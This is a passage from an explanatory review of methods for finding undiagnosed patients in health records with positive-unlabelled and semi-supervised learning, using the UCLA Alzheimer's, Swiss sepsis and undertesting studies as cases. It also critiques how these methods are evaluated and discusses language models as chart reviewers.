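Even a model that found every hidden case would have a PPV of only 40% for white patients and 23% for East Asian patients, but the reported figures are 80% and 77%. Prevalence among the UCLA patients may be higher than in the general population because they see a doctor there every year. In that case, the prevalence figures used in training are too low, and the model learned from too few positives.

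The group that seems most underdiagnosed also depends on which figures are used. By the training figures, East Asian patients are the best diagnosed. Of the patients estimated to have the disease, doctors have coded 53% of East Asian patients, 43% of white patients, and 31% of both African American and Hispanic patients. By the proxy figures, East Asian patients are the worst diagnosed, at 20%, compared with 23% for both white and Hispanic patients and 27% for African American patients.

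### When a group's assumed prevalence is wrong

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 unlabelled patients in a group have the disease, and that a clinic estimates how many are ill and flags that many. The model's 50 highest-ranked patients include 40 cases, its top 100 include 70 and its top 200 include 85.

| Assumed prevalence | Flagged | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
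| 5% | 50 | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| 10% (correct) | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| 20% | 200 | 85 | 15 | 115 |

If the clinic assumes half the true prevalence, it misses twice as many cases. If it assumes twice the true prevalence, it misses half as many but raises almost four times as many false alarms. With separate cut-offs, two groups with the same true prevalence and equally accurate rankings can fall in different rows of this table. Two patients with the same score can then get different advice because their groups' prevalence estimates differ.

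The UCLA pseudo-labels show this trade-off, at least as measured against the proxies. For African Americans, who had the highest assumed prevalence, the positive labels in the training data covered 92.3% of the labelled and proxy cases, and 6.1% of those labels were wrong. For East Asians, who had the lowest assumed prevalence, the positive labels covered 67.4% of such cases, and 0.8% of the labels were wrong. Tran and colleagues attribute the East Asian result to the low assumed prevalence. That prevalence figure came from a meta-analysis whose title points to the underrepresentation of Asian Americans in dementia research.

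Group benefit equality does not reveal a wrong prevalence, because it compares the number of flagged patients with the number expected and can equal 1 in every row of the table. The proxy figures also depend on what doctors write down. If they record fewer memory complaints from one group, that group has fewer proxy cases and a stricter cut-off, and the patients that cut-off misses count as healthy in the test. Unequal testing causes the same problem for diseases defined by laboratory results.

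Tran and colleagues had good reason to avoid the simplest alternative, flagging the same share of every group. If the disease really is more common in one group, equal shares would miss more of that group's cases. But the fairness of separate cut-offs depends on the accuracy of the prevalence estimates used to set them.

### The genetic check

The researchers also had genetic data, which did not come from diagnosis codes, for 18,305 patients they had set aside. They calculated a polygenic risk score for each patient by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants on the risk of Alzheimer's disease. If the model finds real cases, the patients it flags should have higher scores on average than those it does not.

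The flagged patients had a higher average score than the unflagged ones (0.59 compared with 0.41), and the labelled patients averaged 1.01. The flagged average was therefore about 30% of the way from the unflagged average to the labelled one, as would be expected if roughly 30% of the flagged patients resembled diagnosed patients genetically and the rest resembled unflagged ones. This estimate is crude because the averages combine groups with very different typical scores, and undiagnosed patients may have a lower genetic risk than diagnosed ones. Still, it gives little support to a PPV of 80%.

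The pattern held for white, Hispanic and East Asian patients but not for African Americans. Flagged African Americans had slightly lower polygenic scores than unflagged ones (3.83 vs 3.96). Tran and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the score came from a study of people of European ancestry, and such scores often work poorly in other populations. This is plausible, but it means the polygenic score doesn't support the model in a group the model was specifically designed to help.

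The researchers also counted copies of APOE ε4, a gene variant that strongly raises the risk of Alzheimer's. Flagged patients had more copies on average than unflagged ones among white, African American and East Asian patients, but slightly fewer among Hispanic patients. The share with at least one copy was clearly higher among flagged patients only in the white and East Asian groups. The paper notes that the variant raises risk less in African American and Hispanic people than in white people. UCLA Health's press release reports higher polygenic scores and APOE ε4 counts in flagged patients without mentioning any exceptions.

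The p-values for these comparisons are mostly below 0.001, but they come from applying 1,000 versions of the model to the same patients, so they mainly show that retraining gives similar results. Polygenic scores did not differ significantly between proxy cases and other unlabelled patients in the African American, Hispanic or East Asian groups, probably because those groups were small.

Even a clear genetic difference would not show that the model improves on a search for dementia and memory-loss codes. People with those codes should also have a higher genetic risk than average, and the proxy cases showed broadly the same pattern as the flagged patients.

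### Plans for validation

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their proxies are not a true standard, and that wrong proxies could distort the measured accuracy and the prevalence used to set the cut-offs. They plan to check the model by chart review and to test it prospectively in partner health systems. They also want to examine fairness by sex and between rural and urban patients, and to use genetic studies of other ancestries.

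UCLA Health said in its 2026 newsletter that the researchers were still gathering the evidence needed before the model could be used in routine care. The study used records without names, so nobody could invite the flagged patients for a memory assessment, as researchers have done in trials of dementia screening in primary care.

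## Samples of reviewed charts: semi-supervised training and measuring accuracy

The UCLA team tested its model against proxy labels because nobody had checked which unlabelled patients were ill. In other groups, clinicians read the full records of a few hundred patients and decide who has the disease. Developers then combine those decisions with thousands of unread records, either to train a semi-supervised model or to measure an existing model's accuracy. The samples are small because manual review typically costs $100 per patient, according to *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication* (Schuemie, Ostropolets and colleagues, 2025).

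### Estimating accuracy from a few hundred charts

*Semi-Supervised Approaches to Efficient Evaluation of Model Prediction Performance* (Gronsbell and Cai, 2017) showed that unread records can make an estimate of a model's accuracy more precise. Suppose a model gives each patient a low, middle or high score and flags only the high scorers. Clinicians have read 100 randomly drawn charts, and 10,000 records remain unread.

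| | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts read | 75 | 20 | 5 |
| Patients with the disease | 3 (4%) | 8 (40%) | 4 (80%) |
| Unread records | 7,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Estimated cases among the unread | 280 | 800 | 800 |

In the charts alone, the model flags 4 of 15 cases, a sensitivity of 27%. But by chance, high scorers make up only 5% of the sample, compared with 10% of the unread records. To correct for this, Gronsbell and Cai's method uses the charts to estimate the share of patients with the disease at each score, then applies those shares to the unread records. By this estimate, the model flags 800 of 1,880 cases, or 43%.

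Real scores are continuous, so the first step averages the verdicts on charts with similar scores. The estimated risk at score t is

m(t) = Σ K((Sᵢ − t)/h) · yᵢ / Σ K((Sᵢ − t)/h),

where Sᵢ and yᵢ are the score and verdict for chart i, K is a weight that shrinks with distance, and h sets how quickly it shrinks. The estimated sensitivity is the sum of m over the unread patients above the cut-off, divided by the sum of m over all unread patients.

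Statisticians call this filling-in of missing answers imputation. It counts a patient with an estimated risk of 40% as 0.4 of a case, whereas a pseudo-label would classify the patient as either ill or healthy. The model's probabilities don't need to be well calibrated, because the method replaces them with the rates found in the charts.

The gain in precision is limited because the unread records show only how many patients have each score. The proportion of those patients who are ill has to be estimated from the reviewed charts. In the example, using the unread records reduces the variance of the estimated prevalence by about 40%, which is equivalent to clinicians reading 168 charts instead of 100. If the score were unrelated to the disease, the unread records would not improve precision.

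Gronsbell and Cai tested the method on two models at Partners HealthCare in the United States. They had 500 reviewed charts and 43,514 unreviewed records for rheumatoid arthritis, and 455 reviewed charts and 11,743 unreviewed records for multiple sclerosis. The method was at least 85% more efficient than using the reviewed charts alone for every accuracy measure in arthritis, and at least 60% more efficient in multiple sclerosis. An 85% gain in efficiency is roughly equivalent to reviewing 85% more charts.

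### Five diseases at Mass General Brigham

In *ssROC*, Gao, Bonzel and colleagues (2023) extended the method to models trained without any reviewed charts. The models scored patients by how often the disease appeared in each patient's codes and notes, adjusted for the number of notes, for five diseases at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. The researchers used reviewed charts only to measure accuracy. The last two columns show the estimated sensitivity at a cut-off chosen to give 90% specificity.

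| Disease | Charts read | Unread records | Prevalence | Sensitivity, charts only | Sensitivity, with unread records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral aneurysm | 134 | 18,679 | 68% | 35% | 51% |
| Heart failure | 140 | 155,112 | 18% | 36% | 42% |
| Parkinson's disease | 97 | 17,752 | 62% | 34% | 49% |
| Systemic sclerosis | 189 | 4,272 | 43% | 52% | 61% |
| Type 1 diabetes | 121 | 46,013 | 17% | 75% | 69% |

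Gao and colleagues report that using the unread records made the estimates 30% to 60% less variable. The gap of 16 percentage points for cerebral aneurysm shows why lower variability matters. Only about 43 of the 134 reviewed patients did not have an aneurysm, so a cut-off that wrongly flags a tenth of them depends on about four people. The true sensitivity in these data is unknown, but in simulations, where it was known, both methods were close to it on average, and the method that used unread records varied less.

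All the patients in the study, reviewed or not, had at least one code related to the disease. Restricting a study this way is common and saves effort, because most patients without a relevant code do not have the disease. *Clinical knowledge extraction via sparse embedding regression (KESER)* selected its charts the same way for eight diseases, with an average of 545 reviewed patients per disease. But the 51% for cerebral aneurysm is therefore the sensitivity among patients whose records already contain such a code, not among people with an aneurysm that no doctor has suspected.

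The method also requires the reviewed charts to be a random sample of the records, an assumption statisticians call missing completely at random. It resembles SCAR but is much easier to satisfy, because researchers choose which charts to read and can select them at random. SCAR concerns which patients doctors diagnose, which researchers cannot control.

### When unread records help to train a model

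Using unread records to train a classifier is riskier than using them to measure its accuracy. Gronsbell and Cai cite work, beginning with Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo in 2002, which found that unlabelled data can make a classifier worse if the model behind it is wrong. A statistician had written in 1978 that "unclassified observations should certainly not be discarded".

A team with 100 reviewed charts and 50,000 unread records might use a model that assumes patients fall into two groups, the ill and the healthy, each with its own typical record. If the two groups exist and barely overlap, the unread records show where each group lies, and a few charts are enough to tell which group is ill. But the clearest division among the patients may be between those who visit the clinic every month and those who hardly ever come. Because the unread records outnumber the charts 500 to one, the fitted boundary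 would then follow that division, and adding more unread records would only fix it more firmly in the wrong place. A model trained on the 100 charts alone would be less precise, but its boundary would be fitted to separate ill patients from healthy ones.

Unread records therefore help most when patients with the disease have records unlike everyone else's, the reviewed charts are a random sample, and the model's assumptions are roughly right. The first condition is doubtful for early or mild disease.

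Results in practice are mixed. The review *Sepsis in silico* describes a study in which Bashiri and colleagues looked for infections in six hospitals. With nearly 3,000 reviewed charts, semi-supervised models separated infected from uninfected patients about as well as an ordinary supervised model. The unread records may have added little because so many charts had been reviewed. *Label efficient phenotyping for Long COVID using electronic health records* reports that a semi-supervised model for US veterans had a higher PPV and sensitivity than several other methods. That model also extracted symptoms from doctors' notes, so the unread records may explain only part of its advantage.

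### A proof that unlabelled records can do no harm

Some researchers have looked for "safe" methods, which should never do worse than a model trained on the labelled patients alone. One such method, designed for finding patients with rare diseases, comes with a mathematical proof:

1. Train a baseline model on the reliable labels, and let p₀ be the list of probabilities it gives to the unlabelled patients.
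2. Produce several alternative lists, using the structure of the unlabelled records and some less reliable labels.
3. Consider every weighted average of the alternatives, and choose the list p that does best against p₀ in the worst case. If q is the average that turns out to be true, the gain is ‖p₀ − q‖² − ‖p − q‖², where ‖ ‖² adds up the squared differences over all patients.

The solution, p*, is simply the weighted average closest to p₀. The theorem states that if the patients' true disease statuses, y, equal some weighted average of the alternatives, then

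‖p* − y‖ ≤ ‖p₀ − y‖,

so the final list is at least as close to the truth as the baseline.

The proof is correct, but its condition holds only when at least one alternative already gives every patient's true status with complete certainty, and a developer who had such a model would not need the guarantee. A patient's true status is 1 or 0, and each alternative gives a probability between 0 and 1. A weighted average of these probabilities can equal 1 only if every probability with nonzero weight is 1, and can equal 0 only if every one of them is 0.

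Without that condition, the method can do harm. Suppose the baseline gives a patient who has the disease a probability of 60%, and two alternatives give 20% and 40%. The weighted average of the alternatives that is closest to 60% is 40%, so the method lowers the patient's probability to 40%, further from the truth.

If y is read instead as each patient's true risk, the condition is possible but still very hard to meet, because a few weights would have to reproduce the risk of every patient in the database. Even then, the guarantee covers only the total squared error. For a rare disease, nearly all the patients in that total are healthy, so the total error could fall while the few patients with the disease drop down the ranking.

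### Measuring accuracy without confirmed negatives

A team with no reviewed charts has no confirmed negatives, so it often treats the unlabelled patients as healthy when it tests the model. For the AUC, this does little damage if hidden cases are rare. The observed AUC is the chance that a random labelled patient scores above a random unlabelled one. With probability α, the unlabelled patient is a hidden case. Under SCAR, hidden cases score like labelled ones, so the labelled patient comes out ahead half the time. Otherwise the unlabelled patient is healthy, and the chance is the true AUC. Hence

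observed AUC = α/2 + (1 − α) · AUC.

With a true AUC of 0.90, the observed figure is 0.88 if α is 5%, and 0.78 if α is 30%.

PPV depends far more on α, as in the first example of 1,000 patients. Under SCAR, the PPV among unlabelled patients is α times the sensitivity, divided by the share of them whom the model flags. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 60% and flags 4.9% of unlabelled patients. Out of 10,000:

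| | α = 5% | α = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cases | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged patients | 490 | 490 |
| Hidden cases among the flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Hidden cases among the 9,510 not flagged | 200 | 80 |
| PPV | 61% | 24% |

If the observed AUC is 0.88, the corrected AUC is 0.90 in the first column and 0.89 in the second. Readers of a paper that reports only the AUC may therefore be unable to tell whether most of the flagged patients are ill or healthy.

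Labels can also be wrong. Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019) give corrections for both problems in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*. Let β be the share of labelled patients who really have the disease, a the share of labelled patients whom the model flags, and b the share of unlabelled patients whom it flags. Then

sensitivity = [(1 − α) · a − (1 − β) · b] / (β − α),

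false-positive rate = [β · b − α · a] / (β − α).

If a tenth of the labels in the example are wrong and α is 5%, the sensitivity is 66% instead of 60%, and the PPV is 68% instead of 61%. The lower figures understate the model's performance because some of the patients it appeared to miss were wrongly labelled, and the model correctly did not flag them.

Ramola and colleagues tested the corrections on 14 datasets, mostly biomedical, in which they knew the true labels and hid some of them. Treating unlabelled examples as negative made three measures, including F1, look much too low, and made accuracy, the share of all examples classified correctly, look too high. In a theoretical example, the best possible classifier was right 86% of the time, but one that flagged nobody appeared to be right 90% of the time, because 90% of the examples had no label. The corrections recovered the true performance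 almost perfectly when given the correct α and β, but produced slightly high figures when both had to be estimated from the data. The researchers drew the labelled positives at random, so the experiments do not show what happens when SCAR does not hold.

Most PU research avoids this difficulty by using artificial test data. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (Saunders and Freitas, 2022) reviewed 51 papers that proposed PU methods. In 42 of them, the researchers took a fully labelled dataset, hid some of the positive labels for training and tested the model against the true labels. Nine of the 42 tried only one proportion of hidden positives. Of the 51 papers, 37 reported F1, but only seven reported sensitivity and five reported PPV. Five papers gave F1 scores for genuinely unlabelled data without mentioning that such scores depend on SCAR.

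Saunders and Freitas consider artificial data the more robust test, since the true answers are available. This is only partly right for medical screening, because hiding labels at random guarantees that SCAR holds. They recommend using both artificial and real data, and say that checking the true status of unlabelled examples is ideal but usually too expensive. Health researchers are better placed than most to do this, because they can review a sample of a few hundred charts.

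### Sepsis in Swiss hospitals: the cut-off decides the rate

A study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that hospitals often fail to code, shows the problem with unconfirmed negatives. In *Positive and unlabeled learning from hospital administrative data*, Vogel and Cordier (2025) looked for uncoded cases in Swiss hospital data from 2017 to 2019. Of about 2.6 million adult stays, 63,434 (2.4%) had a sepsis code. The researchers reasoned that doctors treat the symptoms of sepsis even when nobody records it, so coded and uncoded cases should have similar costs in the same departments. Their features were 71 cost categories, plus broad groups of diagnoses and procedures.

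They trained three models on the coded stays and a random 250,000 of the others. Two used the spy method, and the third used AdaSampling, which trains a classifier repeatedly and, in each round, is less likely to include examples whose labels look wrong. The spy models had the highest sensitivity to coded sepsis, at 93% and 99.8%, compared with 89% for AdaSampling. But at the same cut-offs, they would have implied that 83% and 61% of all hospital stays involved sepsis.

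The AdaSampling model gave more plausible results, but they depended heavily on the cut-off. Each row below shows the results of relabelling as sepsis every uncoded stay that scores above a given cut-off.

| Cut-off | Uncoded stays relabelled | Implied sepsis rate | Coded stays above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of scores | 50,176 | 4.3% | 39% |
| Top 10% | 63,904 | 4.8% | 44% |
| Top 15% | 110,362 | 6.6% | 57% |
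| Top 20% | 177,901 | 9.2% | 71% |
| Top 25% | 262,331 | 12.4% | 83% |
| Top 30% | 390,376 | 17.2% | 89% |

Vogel and Cordier used earlier chart reviews to judge which rates were realistic. In those studies, reviewers found 2.4 to 4.1 times as much sepsis as the codes showed. The 15% and 20% cut-offs gave rates within that range, at 2.7 and 3.8 times the coded rate, and Vogel and Cordier took this as support for the model.

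A sepsis rate in that range is weak support, because lowering the cut-off of almost any model will eventually produce one. Relabelling 4.3% of the uncoded stays at random would also give a sepsis rate of 6.6%. The check can rule out a model that gives nearly everyone the same top score, as the spy models did, but it cannot show that the relabelled patients had sepsis.

The choice of ratio also matters. The chart reviews found sepsis in 3.3% and 4.1% of patients, both below the lowest rate in the table. The ratios were high partly because the hospitals in those studies had coded sepsis in only 1.0% to 1.4% of patients, about half the Swiss rate. Studies also differ in their definitions of sepsis and their mix of patients, so neither the ratios nor the rates can safely be applied to Switzerland.

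If SCAR holds, the table's figures set an upper limit on the sepsis rate. At the strictest cut-off, the model picks out 39% of coded cases, so it should also pick out 39% of uncoded ones. It relabels 50,176 stays at that cut-off. Even if all of them are sepsis, there are at most about 129,000 uncoded cases, so the total sepsis rate is at most 7.3%. The 9.2% rate at the 20% cut-off must therefore include many false positives.

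SCAR is doubtful here, though. Vogel and Cordier accept that the labelling probability varies with the experience of doctors and coders, but argue that they can still assume SCAR because coders do not look at costs when they assign a diagnosis. Labelling and cost can be related even if coders never see the costs. Intensive care is expensive, and doctors there are probably more likely to recognise sepsis and record it. In one of the chart reviews, coders had coded 62% of true cases when the notes named sepsis and only 8% when they did not.

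The diagnosis groups cause a more direct problem. The main diagnosis was in the infectious diseases chapter in 39% of coded stays, compared with 2% of other stays. The usual sepsis codes belong to that chapter, so some coded patients are in it only because they have the code. Uncoded patients cannot be placed there by a sepsis code, so the model will give them a lower probability of sepsis.

Vogel and Cordier suggest different cut-offs for different users. A regulator who wants to correct payment categories might relabel only the top 5% or 10%, while a hospital could have its staff read the records in the top 20% and confirm each case before changing the code. The second proposal is safer because a clinician determines who had sepsis by reading the record, instead of relying on the cut-off.

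### Which charts to read

A team that can review 500 charts has to decide how many should come from flagged patients. In the example of 10,000 unlabelled patients, a simple random sample of 500 would include only about 25 of the 490 flagged patients. If the true PPV were 61%, an estimate from those 25 charts would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. Reviewing 100 flagged charts and 400 others instead would cut the margin to about 10 points.

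Sensitivity is harder to measure, because missed cases are rare among the patients the model did not flag. Suppose the reviewers find 61 cases in the 100 flagged charts and 8 in the 400 unflagged charts. Scaled up to all patients, that is about 299 cases flagged and 190 missed, a sensitivity of 61%. But the estimate of 190 is based on only eight cases, and allowing for chance, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 45% to 78%. Many studies review only flagged patients, which takes less work, but the number of missed cases is then unknown unless one assumes SCAR.

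Uneven sampling of this kind is harmless if the analysis corrects for it. *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (2025) describes a review of 100 charts, half of them from patients who had been to hospital or an emergency department in the previous two years. These patients made up 32% of the full group, so each of their charts should have a weight of 0.64 (32% divided by 50%) and each of the others a weight of 1.36. If 20% of these patients and 5% of the rest had a disease, the prevalence would be 12.5% in the raw sample and 9.8% after weighting. The veterans study needed weights for the same reason, because it drew one chart from each band of predicted probability.

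*Optimal sampling for positive only electronic health record data* (2023) gives a more elaborate way to choose charts for training. It uses labels that are reliable when present, such as the anchors in the Penn study, to identify which further charts would most reduce the model's errors. Gao and colleagues' method does not yet allow for uneven samples, and they say extending it is difficult when unread records vastly outnumber reviewed charts.

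No sampling plan helps with patients who never had the necessary tests, like many of those in the myelofibrosis review.

### Language models as chart reviewers

Large language models can review records far more cheaply than clinicians, so a sample could include thousands of charts instead of hundreds. Schuemie and colleagues gave four models a summary of each patient's coded diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures, and asked whether the patient had a given disease. Across ten diseases, the best two models had sensitivities of 78% to 98% and specificities of 48% to 98%, measured against human reviewers.

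GPT-4's results depended heavily on the wording of the question. Asked only for a yes or no, it classified nearly every patient as having the disease, with a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 3.2%. The patients had been selected because their records contained a diagnosis code suggesting the disease, and the model treated the code as proof. Adding a reminder that one diagnosis code is not proof, along with instructions on weighing evidence and handling uncertainty, raised specificity to 84% and lowered sensitivity to 87%.

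Schuemie and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify 25,000 possible cases of rheumatoid arthritis for about $900, against an estimated $2.5 million for manual review. It labelled 360 as having the disease. Measured against these labels, a search rule based on codes had a PPV of 56.5% and a sensitivity of 93%. With so few cases, even rare mistakes matter. If GPT-4 wrongly labelled just 1% of the patients without the disease, about 250 of the 360 would be false positives.

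Several later studies gave language models the notes themselves:

- In *Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections*, the model recognised 16 of 20 infections caused by a central line, but correctly ruled out only 7 of 20 others. Most of the disagreements with infection specialists arose because the model had seen only part of the chart. With the missing facts added, it got 18 and 15 right.
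- *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to find severe diarrhoea in the records of patients on a drug for Rett syndrome, a rare neurological disorder. It agreed with 84% of 183 expert labels. Its PPV was 71%, and its reported scores imply that it missed about a third of the cases.
- Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, had GPT-5.2 mark 17 kinds of neurological problem in 100 clinic notes. They found that it agreed with human annotators nearly as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

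Some apparent model errors are actually mistakes in the data that people recorded. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* compared a model's output with data that staff had recorded during routine cancer care, and a manual check found that about 7.5% of the staff's entries were wrong.

Agreement with doctors can also be a poor guide to which model to use. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models found missed diagnoses in 288 emergency visits. Two doctors had reviewed each visit, and together they identified 39 missed diagnoses. GPT-5 mini agreed with individual doctors more than the other models did, and almost as much as the doctors agreed with one another. But among 97 patients whom the hospital had moved to intensive care within a day of admission,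 it found only 1 of 18 missed diagnoses. It was right about 78 of the 97 patients, one fewer than if it had answered no every time.

Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the doctors least, but it found 18 of 21 missed diagnoses among patients who had gone home and returned within three days. It also wrongly flagged 75 of the other 170 patients. For a first pass before a doctor reads the chart, false alarms are preferable to missed diagnoses. Marks and colleagues estimate that choosing the best model and cut-off for each group would have halved the reading time while finding at least 80% of the missed diagnoses.

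Using a model's verdicts directly to estimate prevalence is riskier. With GPT-4's sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 84%, a disease that affects 5% of patients would appear to affect about 20%, because most of the positive verdicts would come from healthy people. If the error rates are known, one can correct for them:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

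But a small error in the specificity can change the corrected prevalence considerably. If the developers believed the specificity was 87% instead of 84%, they would estimate a prevalence of about 9% instead of 5%. The error rates must also come from similar patients, because a specificity measured among people with suspicious codes may not apply to everyone else.

Clinicians still need to read some of the charts. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, a randomised trial published in 2026, a small language model judged whether doctors had followed a sepsis protocol. It had agreed with experts 90% of the time in earlier tests, but three experienced staff members reviewed each eligible case before a final decision.

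A random sample of charts reviewed by experts may be enough to measure a screening model's accuracy. A language model could estimate every patient's chance of disease. Gronsbell and Cai's method could treat that estimate as the score and use the charts clinicians reviewed to find how often patients with each score are ill. The language model's mistakes would make the accuracy estimate less precise, but would not systematically raise or lower it.

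## Sepsis and heart attack: when untested patients count as healthy

When a laboratory test defines a disease, a chart reviewer cannot tell whether an untested patient had it. The doctor who decides whether to order the test therefore also decides whether the patient can get a label. Several definitions of sepsis, for example, depend on a blood culture, so a patient without one counts as free of sepsis. Developers train many prediction models on these labels because doctors may test only a small fraction of patients, and a model trained on those alone may not work for everyone else.

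Let t = 1 if a doctor orders the test and t = 0 if not. If the test is always right, the label is

s = t · y,

so a patient needs both the disease and the test to get a positive label. The labelling probability e(x) is now the chance that a doctor tests an ill patient with record x. These records also contain patients whose test came back negative, which most of the earlier examples lacked. Counting untested patients as healthy merges these confirmed negatives with people nobody checked.

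### Disparate censorship and undertesting

In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) studied what happens to such a model when doctors test some groups more than others. In their causal model, a patient's features x determine the disease y. Whether the patient is tested, t, depends on both x and the patient's group a, such as race, sex or hospital. They assume that x contains every direct cause of the disease, so doctors have no information about a patient's risk that is missing from x. Labelling is therefore selected at random (SAR).

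They define two terms:

- Disparate censorship means that doctors test two groups at different rates, P₀(t=1) ≠ P₁(t=1).
- Undertesting means that doctors test one group less than another at the same risk r. Group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 if ∫ max(0, P₀(t=1|r) − P₁(t=1|r)) dr > 0.

Either can occur without harming anyone, and undertesting can occur even when the overall testing rates are equal. Suppose doctors test 200 of 1,000 patients in each group. In group 0, they test all 100 high-risk patients and 100 others. In group 1, they test 200 of the 300 high-risk patients and nobody else. The rates match, but a third of the high-risk patients in group 1 go untested, compared with none in group 0.

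The integral adds up the gaps across levels of risk without weighting them by the number of patients at each level, so a gap that affects three people can count as much as one that affects three thousand.

### When one group's ranking suffers

Chang and colleagues then examined three settings to see when undertesting makes a model rank one group's patients less accurately. They compared the groups by the AUC within each group and by the cross-group AUC, the chance that a case from one group scores above a non-case from the other.

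In the first setting, both groups have the same mix of features, and patients with the same features have the same risk in either group. Even if doctors undertest one group, no ranking gap appears, because the features do not distinguish the groups and the model underestimates risk equally in both. The undertested group still has more missed diagnoses.

In the second setting, a given feature carries the same risk in both groups, but one group has more patients with worrying features. A gap appears if doctors undertest this high-risk group and miss cases. Suppose 100 patients have moderate signs, 100 have severe signs, and all 200 are ill. The low-risk group includes 80 of the patients with moderate signs and 20 of those with severe signs. If doctors test only the low-risk group, 80% of patients with moderate signs get a positive label, but only 20% of those with severe signs do. The model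 learns that moderate signs are more dangerous, which mostly lowers the high-risk group's scores. If doctors test only the high-risk group, the percentages swap and the model correctly learns that severe signs are more dangerous.

In the third setting, the groups have the same mix of features, but the features relate to disease differently in each group. For instance, women having a heart attack may have different symptoms from men. The gap disappears if doctors judge each group by the signs that matter in that group and the model is also given each patient's group. This holds even if doctors demand stronger signs from one group. If doctors look for men's symptoms in women, they miss high-risk women as well as borderline ones, and the ranking by risk is lost.

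The proofs rely on the strong assumptions that the features separate ill from healthy patients perfectly and that doctors test everyone above a fixed threshold, plus a few others at random.

The simulations followed the same rules, with ten features and disease defined as a score of 5 or more. Chang and colleagues raised the testing threshold for one group in steps from 5 to 7. Raising it for the high-risk group widened both ranking gaps. When they raised it for the low-risk group instead, the AUC gap never exceeded 0.01 and the cross-group gap stayed between 0.04 and 0.06, even as doctors came to miss nearly every case in that group. A hospital that checked only the ranking gaps would conclude that the model was fair.

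Chang and colleagues compared testing rates for 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 admissions of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. Doctors ordered seven of nine common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays, significantly less often for Black patients. With so many admissions, even a small difference is statistically significant. The comparison also does not adjust for how ill the patients were, so it establishes disparate censorship but, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, does not prove undertesting.

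### An expectation-maximization method

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, proposed a training method for this situation. It keeps the negative results of tested patients and gives untested patients a probability of disease instead of a negative label. Expectation-maximization is a general technique that alternates between guessing missing values and refitting a model to the guesses. Their version works as follows:

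1. Train a disease model f(x) on tested patients only.
2. Train a second model on everyone to estimate t̂, the chance that a doctor would test a patient with these features from this group.
3. Give each patient a value Q. For tested patients, Q is the test result. For untested patients, Q is f(x), the current estimate of their risk.
4. Refit f on all patients by minimising the sum of ℓ(Q, f(x)) + Q · ℓ(s, f(x) · t̂), where ℓ is the usual penalty for a predicted probability that disagrees with a label.
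5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

The first penalty in step 4 keeps f close to the guesses. The second compares the recorded label with f(x) · t̂, the chance of being both ill and tested. An untested patient has s = 0, so this penalty lowers the estimate, and more so when t̂ is high. If Q is 40%, the best value of f(x) for that patient alone is 39% when t̂ is 10%, and 30% when t̂ is 90%. This is meant to offset the inflated scores that a model trained on labels gives to patients whom doctors test often.

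The method also assumes that doctors act only on what is in the record. If that is true, the data are unlimited and f can take any shape, we can work out what the estimates converge to for two kinds of patient with the same true risk.

| | Doctors test 90% | Doctors test 10% |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 30% | 30% |
| Model that counts untested patients as healthy | 27% | 3% |
| Model trained on tested patients only | 30% | 30% |
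| Chang and Wiens's method | 45% | 39% |

The method removes most of the ninefold difference, but its scores are too high to use as probabilities because step 4 counts each tested case twice. Training on tested patients alone gives the right answer here. With limited data, however, that model has few examples of the patients doctors rarely test, so it has to extrapolate.

The simulations show this trade-off. In the main simulation, doctors tested a quarter of patients, and one group had half the disease rate of the other but twice the chance of being tested. Chang and Wiens tried many relationships between features and disease. The tested-only model had the highest median AUC, at 0.815, compared with 0.787 for the new method and 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy. But the tested-only model's lowest AUC was 0.623, compared with 0.768 for the new method. The new method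 also had the smallest median difference between the two groups' ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every cut-off.

For sepsis, Chang and Wiens studied 5,301 patients from MIMIC-III, an older version of the same database. They used 13 features from the first three hours to predict who would develop sepsis in the next eight. About 90% of these patients had a blood culture, so they treated the recorded sepsis status as true. They then hid labels using invented testing policies based on qSOFA, a short score for spotting patients at risk of sepsis.

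When one racial group was 1.5 times as likely to be tested as the other, the new method had a median AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.633 for a model trained on every label and 0.593 for the best competing method. Three methods had a smaller median gap between Black and white patients than the new method, although one of them ranked patients worse than chance. The test set had only about 1,060 patients, and even the model trained on every label was a weak predictor. The simulated doctors used only recorded features, so the experiment could not show what happens when real doctors use information that isn't in the record.

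### Heart attack: what doctors know and the record does not

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) found that emergency doctors do know more. The study covers 246,265 emergency visits to a leading US hospital between 2010 and 2015. It defines a heart attack as a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. The definitive test is catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into those arteries and injects dye. Some patients have a stress test first. Doctors ordered one of these tests after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients then had a stent or bypass operation, which the study counts as a positive result.

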